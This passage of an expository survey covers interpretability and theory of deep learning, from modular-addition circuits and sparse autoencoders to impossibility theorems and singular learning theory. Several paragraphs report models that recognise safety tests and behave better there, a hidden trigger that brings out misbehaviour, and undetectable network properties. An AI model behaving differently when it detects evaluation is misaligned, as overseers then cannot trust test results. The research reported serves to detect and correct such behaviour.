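*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training leads to sines and cosines when a table of memorised answers would fit the training data just as well. The explanation is derived for a simpler network, with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. It relies on the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the example where this gap is smallest. Doubling all the weights would widen the gap without improving the method, so the paper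 compares networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that, with a very light penalty on weight size, the best possible network is the one with the largest margin.

They proved that in every such network each hidden unit uses a single frequency, provided there are enough hidden units (448 for a clock of 113). Networks that mix frequencies can also get every sum right, but with a smaller margin. The proof derives a network's internal structure from its architecture, data and objective. However, it describes the best possible network without showing that training will reach it, and it needs an unusual weight penalty. It also predicts that all 56 frequencies will appear, whereas Nanda's transformer used five. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how little we can infer from the theorem about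 a different architecture.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how networks learn to add on a clock of 23 numbers. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with one. In their theoretical model, a unit's output multiplies three weights together, so the strength *m* of a frequency grows at a rate of roughly *m*². If two frequencies start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only 0.1 by the time the first reaches 1.1, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. The frequency a unit learns depends on these starting strengths and on how well the unit's incoming and outgoing weights initially line up, so it can be predicted from the starting weights.

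A single unit gives unreliable scores, but the errors mostly cancel when many units add their scores. He and colleagues proved that two false peaks remain, at double each input number. For 9 + 5 on the 23-number clock, the highest peak is at the right answer, 14, and the peaks at 18 and 10 are about half as high.

The proofs assume that units square their inputs, but the experiments mainly used ReLU. To check whether this matters, the researchers replaced ReLU in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring but fell to about 4% with cubing, which is the level expected from guessing. Squaring is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ReLU on this task.

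*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) still describes the question of why training produces this structure as not fully answered. It objects that an earlier analysis starts by breaking the weights into frequencies, and so assumes that frequencies are the right thing to look at. Theorists knew to start there because Nanda and colleagues had already found frequencies by taking apart a network trained on this task, which showed the theorists what they had to derive.

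### How an explanation shortens a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The 151 networks they trained gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs on average.

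These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. A proof can use this structure to avoid checking most inputs. Attention blends the effects of the numbers in a list, so a list with several different small numbers is never harder than the hardest list that repeats one of them instead. If a network is right on 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25, and on a few similar lists, it must also be right on 7, 12, 40, 25.

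| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, but it doesn't rule out failures on almost 800,000 inputs. The third doesn't rule out failures on five million. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the numbers, and a short proof has to assume the worst case for everything else that affects it.

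These allowances add up quickly. If a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 100. Someone who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified three consecutive sets of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One alternative they mention is to estimate the typical case instead of guaranteeing a bound on the worst case, which is the approach behind what some safety researchers call heuristic explanations.

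The strength of the guarantee can also be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee and a complicated one lengthens the proof.

By this standard, even the explanation of modular addition was incomplete. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that Nanda's team had shown what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how the layer does the calculation. Yip's team studied a variant that Zhong and colleagues had named the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of the result. For 9 and 5, the average lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling gives 420°.

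Yip and colleagues found that the layer does the doubling by approximating the area under a curve, with each hidden unit contributing one thin rectangle. This let them bound the layer's error from its weights alone, without running it on every pair of numbers. The averaging fails when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre and has no clear direction. The network partly makes up for this by using extra frequencies.

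All of these proofs are about tiny networks and require an exact definition of a correct answer, which would be hard to give for a chatbot's honesty.

### More features than neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published an early account of circuits in a full-sized image-recognition network. They found neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and traced how a later neuron detects cars by combining these features, with the windows above the wheels. But they also found neurons that can't be usefully labeled because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

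The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features by giving each a direction in the plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU unit turns into zero. If two features are present at strength 1, the measurement for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This error hardly matters when features are rare. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together in one case in 10,000 on average. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare enough.

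A researcher who sees only the activity of the two neurons has to recover the three directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this by learning to describe the first network's activity as a sum of features from a long list. The difficulty is that one pattern of activity can have many descriptions. In the example, the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 produce exactly the same activity as strengths of 2, 1 and 1. The autoencoder's training therefore minimises

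squared error of the description + λ × (sum of the strengths).

Both descriptions have zero error, but the first has a loss of λ and the second 4λ, so training favors the one with a single feature. This works only if the network uses few features at a time.

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method to find thousands of features, including ones for DNA sequences and Arabic script, in a tiny language model whose middle layer had 512 neurons. The following year they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amplifying the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model identify itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's output, but a list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer.

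### From Dallas to Austin

To follow those steps, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the replacement differed from the original, then drew a graph of how the features influence one another and the output.

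One prompt required Claude to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

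Other graphs showed methods that nobody had programmed. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were often active before the second line began, and changing those features changed the line. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

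The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. In its post about this research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do.

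### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were missing from its training data. A detector built from sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar requests, though it should have done better if those features are the ones the model really uses. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

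DeepMind's negative results with sparse autoencoders are compatible with Anthropic's positive results in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, because the methods were used for different tasks. To train a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. Lindsey's team had no labelled examples of planning in poems, and had at first expected the model to improvise its rhymes. Still, developers can name many of the dangers they want to detect, and for those, probes, the simpler tool, worked better.

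Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, was by then running the DeepMind team. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

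*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) set out the team's new approach. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a later safety problem, and would try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave the example of a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic reduced this awareness by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Steering worked better than more complicated methods and did not require the researchers to understand how the model recognised the test.

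### The case for full understanding, and a case against it

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim the same month. He argued that understanding why a system works lets people fix it more reliably than patching whatever fails a test, and that researchers can measure their progress towards such understanding. He and his colleagues had recently trained small language models in which almost every weight was zero. These models had so few connections that the researchers could trace a complete circuit, such as the one that determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Training them takes far more computing power than training ordinary models of similar ability, so the method doesn't yet help with the models people use.

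*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects to how the pragmatic camp measures success. Explaining a model's internals takes extra work, and if researchers then judge the result by whether it beats a method that skips that work, the projects that survive will be those that improve the score, whether or not they improve understanding. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* rightly added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, but plenty of research with no foreseeable use never turns out to be useful. The more specific weakness of the pragmatic approach is that a proxy task can test only for problems someone has already thought of, and nobody had thought to test whether training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis.

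In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that large models can be fully understood. They argued that these models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour can't be reduced to simple interactions between parts. A model can take up a terabyte, and they thought it implausible that anyone could compress this into an explanation a person could hold in mind. They recommended studying large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead, as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules.

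The modular addition network doesn't refute the critics. Researchers could reduce its more than 200,000 weights to a page of trigonometry because the task has a short rule. Facts about balloons and state capitals don't follow one, as Lillicrap and Kording had argued in 2019. The comparison with the weather helps the critics' case less. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because physicists have worked out how air behaves in bulk, but nobody has comparable equations for the large-scale patterns in a language model. The objection is therefore strong against a complete explanation of a large model but much weaker against explaining one mechanism, such as the step from Dallas to Texas. Researchers can discover a danger by explaining single mechanisms, but they can't rule out others this way.

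### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a large-scale pattern of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate, unconscious systems, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of those systems can read from.

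The researchers looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. At a chosen layer, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect the words it produces, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from the effects of a particular context. The lens can translate the activity at any point into a list of words the model is disposed to produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

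Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. With all the word directions suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the active words included "fake" and "fictional", and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. Developers can use this to partly correct for models that behave better when they recognise a test.

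Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which were not part of the training. When they removed the new representations from the workspace, most of the improvement disappeared.

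This comes closer than most interpretability research to choosing training that will produce a desired behaviour, because the researchers derived the method from an explanation and then tried it. But they predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size, and only for a model they had already analysed. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

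Outside checks have been fairly limited so far. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the brain theory that inspired much of the work. They had discussed the research with one of its authors while it was under way, and it changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

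### Principles or natural history

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology and their tools to the microscope. An early naturalist with a microscope could describe a flea in great detail but not predict what the next insect would look like. Interpretability would yield principles if findings from one network let researchers predict what they will find in another.

Modular addition partly passes this test. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates pictures of numbers, and that model also grokked. But the details vary a good deal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple one-layer networks use every available frequency while one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the hyperparameters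 can produce a different circuit. The paper looks for the common pattern at a more abstract level. Before training a new network on this task, someone could predict with some confidence that it will use sines and cosines, but it would be harder to predict whether it will use the clock or the pizza method.

For language models, superposition is the best candidate for a principle. Researchers worked it out in toy networks, it explains why single neurons are so hard to label, and Liu and colleagues used it to estimate a scaling exponent. Most of the other findings describe particular models. The Dallas graph, for example, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, and researchers would have to repeat the tracing on a newer model to learn whether it takes the same steps.

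Such descriptions may still lead to principles, as they did for modular addition. Morwani and colleagues derived the structure of the best possible network within a year of Nanda's description, and He and colleagues analyzed the training about three years after that description. But both derivations concern simplified networks with one task and a known rule. Nobody has yet derived why training on ordinary text gives a model a separate step for Texas, or a workspace.

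## Mathematical arguments that prediction has limits

Nobody has derived the inner workings of a language model from its training, but that doesn't show whether it can be done. Some researchers argue that certain predictions are impossible in principle, and several support this with theorems. How much these theorems limit a theory of deep learning depends on whether real networks meet their assumptions, which they often don't.

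### Learning without assumptions

Wolpert (1996) proved the best-known theorem, called "no free lunch", in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It states that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on examples outside its training data. For example, suppose a shopper has eaten two good mangoes and wants to judge two more. Averaged over every combination of good and bad, an optimist who predicts that both will be good does as well as a contrarian who predicts that both will be bad.

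| The two new mangoes | Optimist's correct answers | Contrarian's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 2 | 0 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The same thing happens with any number of mangoes and any method of prediction. Engineers often choose between algorithms by checking which does best on held-out data. Averaged over all problems, choosing the one that does worst would work just as well. As *No Free Lunch Theorems* sets out, this version of the theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise and that each answer is either right or wrong.

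This result and the classical bounds are both true, though they seem to contradict each other. Under the classical bounds, a model from a small class that fits plenty of training data will probably do well on new data. If coin flips decided which mangoes were good, a straight line would almost never separate 50,000 of them correctly, so the bound would almost never fail. But if a line did separate them by luck, it would still classify only about half of the uneaten mangoes correctly.

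The theorem depends on counting every possible labelling equally. Almost all labellings are noise, and fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The theorem therefore averages over problems that nearly all resemble the random-label experiment, in which networks did no better than chance on new photographs. Real photographs and text have far more structure. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that some algorithms beat others once the problems have structure, and Wolpert discusses several "free lunch" theorems of this kind in his later article *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

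The no-free-lunch theorem shows that any theory of deep learning has to include assumptions about the data, not that such a theory is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, also reject the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. They argue that many standard algorithms receive their assumptions from the user, in the form of a model, and that an algorithm can be justified relative to that model. This works well for someone who has chosen to fit a straight line, but it's harder to apply to a deep network because nobody has written down its assumptions.

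### Checking every possible program

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The length of a program's code isn't behavioural and is easy to check.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary safety checker that is never wrong. An adversary writes a program that contains a copy of the checker and uses it to check the program's own code. If the checker labels the program "safe", the program does something harmful, and if the checker labels it "unsafe", it behaves well. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

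The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has used this theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he reasons that safety is a non-trivial property, so we can't test arbitrary AI systems for it automatically. He quotes an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that developers don't have to control a machine that arrived from outer space because they can design their own. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. He estimates that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, so he thinks we will probably face an arbitrary one.

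This answer uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not proofs about a particular program, however careless its makers were. For example, we can prove that the taxi model never predicts a negative fare for a positive distance. The small transformers in Gross and colleagues' proofs also came from ordinary training, and nobody had designed them to be easy to verify.

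An ordinary network also differs from the programs in Rice's proof because it always finishes. Melo and colleagues note that it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so in principle one could test every input. This is impossible in practice, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶. The problem in Rice's proof returns if developers run a language model in a loop until it stops on its own, because it may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps and adding a filter that replaces any output that fails a test. The filter guarantees only that outputs pass the test, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining a test that captures what people want.

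Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem remains even for finite machines. He counts a system as unsafe if it misbehaves on even one input. He accepts that one could in principle check a single fixed system, though this may take impossibly long. But a system that rewrites its own code could turn into many others, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no general method can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Like Rice's theorem, these results concern one method for all systems, so developers could still check each new version separately or restrict what the system may change. He regards such restrictions as necessary but thinks they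 make the system less general.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an individual network can have properties that no efficient inspection will find.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also gives his own argument that no person can predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any human. Anyone who could predict them all could also make them, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. At most, this argument rules out predicting every decision. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win even though they couldn't predict its moves. Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions remain possible.

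### Networks that can imitate any learner

A theory of deep learning might also fail because deep learning is too varied. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some efficient algorithm can learn a kind of task from a reasonable number of examples, gradient descent can learn it almost as accurately. An algorithm is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The proof sets the network's starting weights so that training makes the network carry out the other algorithm.

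A theory that covered every network and every set of starting weights would therefore have to cover every efficient learning algorithm, including those nobody has invented. No simple theory could do that. But the proof needs carefully constructed starting weights and updates based on one example at a time, whereas engineers normally start with random weights and average each update over a batch of examples.

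Abbe and Sandon also proved that gradient descent loses this universality when the batches are large enough and the updates contain a little noise. Their main example is parity. Suppose each input is a row of 100 ones and zeros, and the label records whether a secret subset of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. With algebra, one can usually find the subset from slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent depends on gradual improvement, but a guess that wrongly includes or omits just one position agrees with the true label only half the time, the same as a random guess. The average over many examples therefore gives almost no information about which way to change the weights, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the length of the row.

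The task is much easier if the secret subset always has three positions. A row of 100 digits then has only 161,700 possible subsets, compared with about 10³⁰ when the subset can be any size, and gradient descent can learn the task. This result is consistent with Michaud's networks, which learned 500 parity tasks with three digits each.

Ordinary training can therefore learn a narrower range of things than specially prepared training, which makes a theory of ordinary training more plausible. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random weights should fail to learn a function in a reasonable time if the outputs of random, untrained networks have almost no correlation with it. This would make it possible to predict some failures in advance.

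### The ragged edge of successful training

For the taxi model, the boundary between successful and failed training is a single learning rate, 0.25. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped the same kind of boundary for a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights. He gave each of the network's two layers of weights its own learning rate, trained the network with millions of combinations, and coloured each combination according to whether the loss converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about fifty times.

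New detail kept appearing as the scale changed by a factor of more than ten billion, so the boundary is a fractal. The Mandelbrot set arises in a similar way, from repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant. The set consists of the constants for which the result doesn't grow without limit. Gradient descent also repeats one operation many times. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal boundaries in all six setups he tried, including a linear network and a network trained on a single example.

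*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the work to transformers, lists the fractal dimensions he measured as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. The dimension determines how much it helps to know the learning rates more precisely. With a smooth boundary, ten times the precision makes the region of uncertain outcomes ten times smaller. With a dimension of 1.17, it becomes about seven times smaller, and with 1.98 it shrinks by only about 5%.

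So no simple formula can give the exact boundary for these networks. But far from the boundary, a small change in the learning rate makes little difference, and some parts of the boundary aren't fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer learns, and its training has an exact solution. Sohl-Dickstein also chose by hand which regions to examine. The boundary still matters to engineers because the best settings often lie close to it. However, the experiment concerns only whether training succeeds, not how the trained network behaves.

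### Computations without shortcuts

The formula for the taxi model gives the result of step fifty without running every step before it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram linked machine learning to what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running every step. One of his standard examples is a row of black and white cells, where a short rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that he thinks nobody can find the millionth row without working through the earlier ones.

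On Wolfram's account, training searches through a huge supply of complicated computations and keeps whatever happens to work, rather than building a mechanism with understandable parts. His company's website describes the book version as explaining why the field "may never yield a simple unifying theory".

The idea that trained networks are computationally irreducible is a conjecture based on simple models, and nobody has proved it in general. It's false for at least one network, since Nanda and colleagues reduced one that does modular addition to a page of trigonometry. Scaling laws are also a kind of shortcut, though they predict only the loss. Wolfram expects such exceptions. In a passage quoted in *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024), he writes that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", and that these make science possible. The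 physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found such pockets in cellular automata like Wolfram's. According to Yampolskiy, they showed that some processes that are irreducible in detail are predictable at a large scale.

### Higher levels with their own laws

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson explained why this kind of description has to be worked out separately. He agreed that everything obeys a few basic laws but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. An ammonia molecule, for example, is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms below. Under quantum mechanics, such a lopsided molecule can't stay as it is, and ammonia turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and does so a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does, so chemists can treat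 its shape as permanent. Physicists had all the basic laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

Knowing all of a network's code and weights therefore doesn't give us a theory of what it will do. But Anderson also held that each level has its own laws, some of which become exact only in an infinitely large system. Theorists who study infinitely wide networks are looking for laws of this sort, though they may not find enough of them. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture. This warning could apply to language models, since they contain a good deal of culture.

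A gas is a case where the higher level turned out to be simple. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and every collision magnifies any error in predicting their paths, so nobody can track them. Pressure is much easier to predict. Molecules that move twice as fast hit the walls twice as often and twice as hard, which makes the pressure four times as high. The full formula is

pressure = ⅓ × density × average squared speed.

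Nitrogen at 25 °C has an average squared speed of about 265,000 m²/s². At a density of 1.145 kg/m³, the formula gives about 101,000 pascals, normal atmospheric pressure. Irregularities in the motion of single molecules mostly cancel, and in a litre of gas they typically change the total by less than one part in a hundred billion.

Laws about averages can therefore hold even when exact prediction is impossible. No law of mechanics prevents all the air in a bottle from gathering in one half of it, but this is so unlikely that engineers can ignore it. In the same way, Rice's adversarial program and Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks don't rule out a theory of the networks that training usually produces. This argument doesn't answer the no-free-lunch theorem, which is already about an average, but real data are very unlike the average problem that the theorem describes.

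### When averages aren't enough

Safety may depend on rare cases that don't show up in an average. Physicists can predict some rare events in a gas because they know the distribution of its molecules' speeds. For example, they can calculate what tiny fraction of the molecules in a planet's upper atmosphere move fast enough to escape into space. A theory of deep learning could also predict rare behaviour if it gave the whole distribution of a model's outputs, but a scaling law gives only the average loss. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. After a million random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

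Even knowing the full distribution wouldn't be enough if someone were looking for the failures. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety research as a search for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. Gas molecules hit the walls of a tank at random, but people deliberately look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Anyone who knew the hidden tag in Betley's experiment could easily bring out misbehaviour that random testing would almost never have found.

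Errors in AI systems also may not cancel out the way the motions of molecules do. A company may run a million copies of a model with identical weights, and an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too.

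## Theories built to serve AI safety, 2022–2026

Most theorists of deep learning want to explain why it works so well. Since about 2022, a few small groups have instead developed theories to help predict and prevent dangerous behaviour, including rare failures that don't show up in an average. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, defends this work with another episode from the history of steam. In 1817 a ship's boiler exploded in Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which engineers could adopt without a theory of heat. In Hoogland's account, the committee also asked for long-term research, because engine pressures were clearly rising. He thinks AI developers, who already have their own tests and safeguards, now need long-term research too.

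### Why flat regions of the loss matter

Together with the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others, Hoogland leads Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. In the two-weight taxi formula, *fare = a × b × distance*, the right price of 3 pounds per kilometre can come from 1 × 3, 2 × 1.5 or any other pair with the same product. Larger networks have more kinds of redundancy. For example, if a ReLU unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output.

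The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. To find out which region of weights the learner will favour, one compares the regions' free energies:

free energy ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*.

Here *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the average loss at the region's best point, and λ is the learning coefficient. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy, and a region's free energy is lower when it fits the data better or has a lower λ.

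The learning coefficient measures how fast the set of nearly perfect weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly perfect" gets stricter. For a model with one weight, *w*, whose best value is 0, the table shows how wide a range of weights keeps the loss below a tolerance ε.

| Tolerance ε | Width of the range if the loss is *w*² | Width of the range if the loss is *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
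| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

With a loss of *w*², the width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. A loss of *w*⁴ is much flatter near zero, and the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In a larger model, the volume of good weights is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

If a model has no redundancy, each weight adds 1/2 to λ. The two-weight taxi formula has a λ of 1/2 instead of 1, because only the product of its weights affects the fare. Watanabe proved that, with enough data, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/*n*. The classical version of this result uses half the number of weights in place of λ. For a billion weights and a million examples, it gives an excess loss of 500, which is as uninformative as the VC bounds. A redundant network can have a much lower λ and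 therefore a much lower expected loss.

The free energy formula also implies that learning can proceed in jumps. Suppose a broad region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 2, while a narrow one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10.

| Examples | Free energy, broad region | Free energy, narrow region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 124 | 169 |
| 7,100 | 799 | 799 |
| 10,000 | 1,118 | 1,092 |

With little data, the learner assigns the broad region a higher probability, although it fits slightly worse. The odds reverse quickly as data is added, because a small difference in free energy means a large difference in probability. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are about 30 to 1 in favour of the broad region at 6,700 examples and nearly 40 to 1 against it at 7,500. Physicists call this kind of switch a phase transition.

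### Detecting stages of training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it at the weights a training run has reached, using a definition from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). They nudge the weights at random many times, favouring places where the loss stays low, and measure how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = *n*β × (average loss after nudging − original loss).

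The number *n*β controls how strongly the nudges are biased away from high losses. If it is 100, the nudges raise a loss of *w*² by 0.005 on average and a loss of *w*⁴ by 0.0025. The estimates are then 0.5 and 0.25, which are correct.

The researchers also have to keep the nudged weights close to the original ones. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a compromise in which the weights explore the whole region around a minimum without entering neighbouring regions. In a large network, nobody can see where one region ends, so the estimate depends partly on judgement.

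*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages. The main example was a two-layer language model with about three million weights. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then learned longer common phrases. After that, it developed attention heads that continue repeated patterns, a skill called induction, in two steps. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", a model with this skill can predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

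Researchers can estimate λ without first reverse-engineering the network, which Nanda and colleagues had to do for modular addition, so λ is more useful for spotting unexpected changes. It doesn't show what has changed, though, so researchers needed separate tests to identify the skill acquired at each stage. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) narrows the search by applying the measurement to parts of the network, such as single attention heads.

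### Choosing data to shape a model

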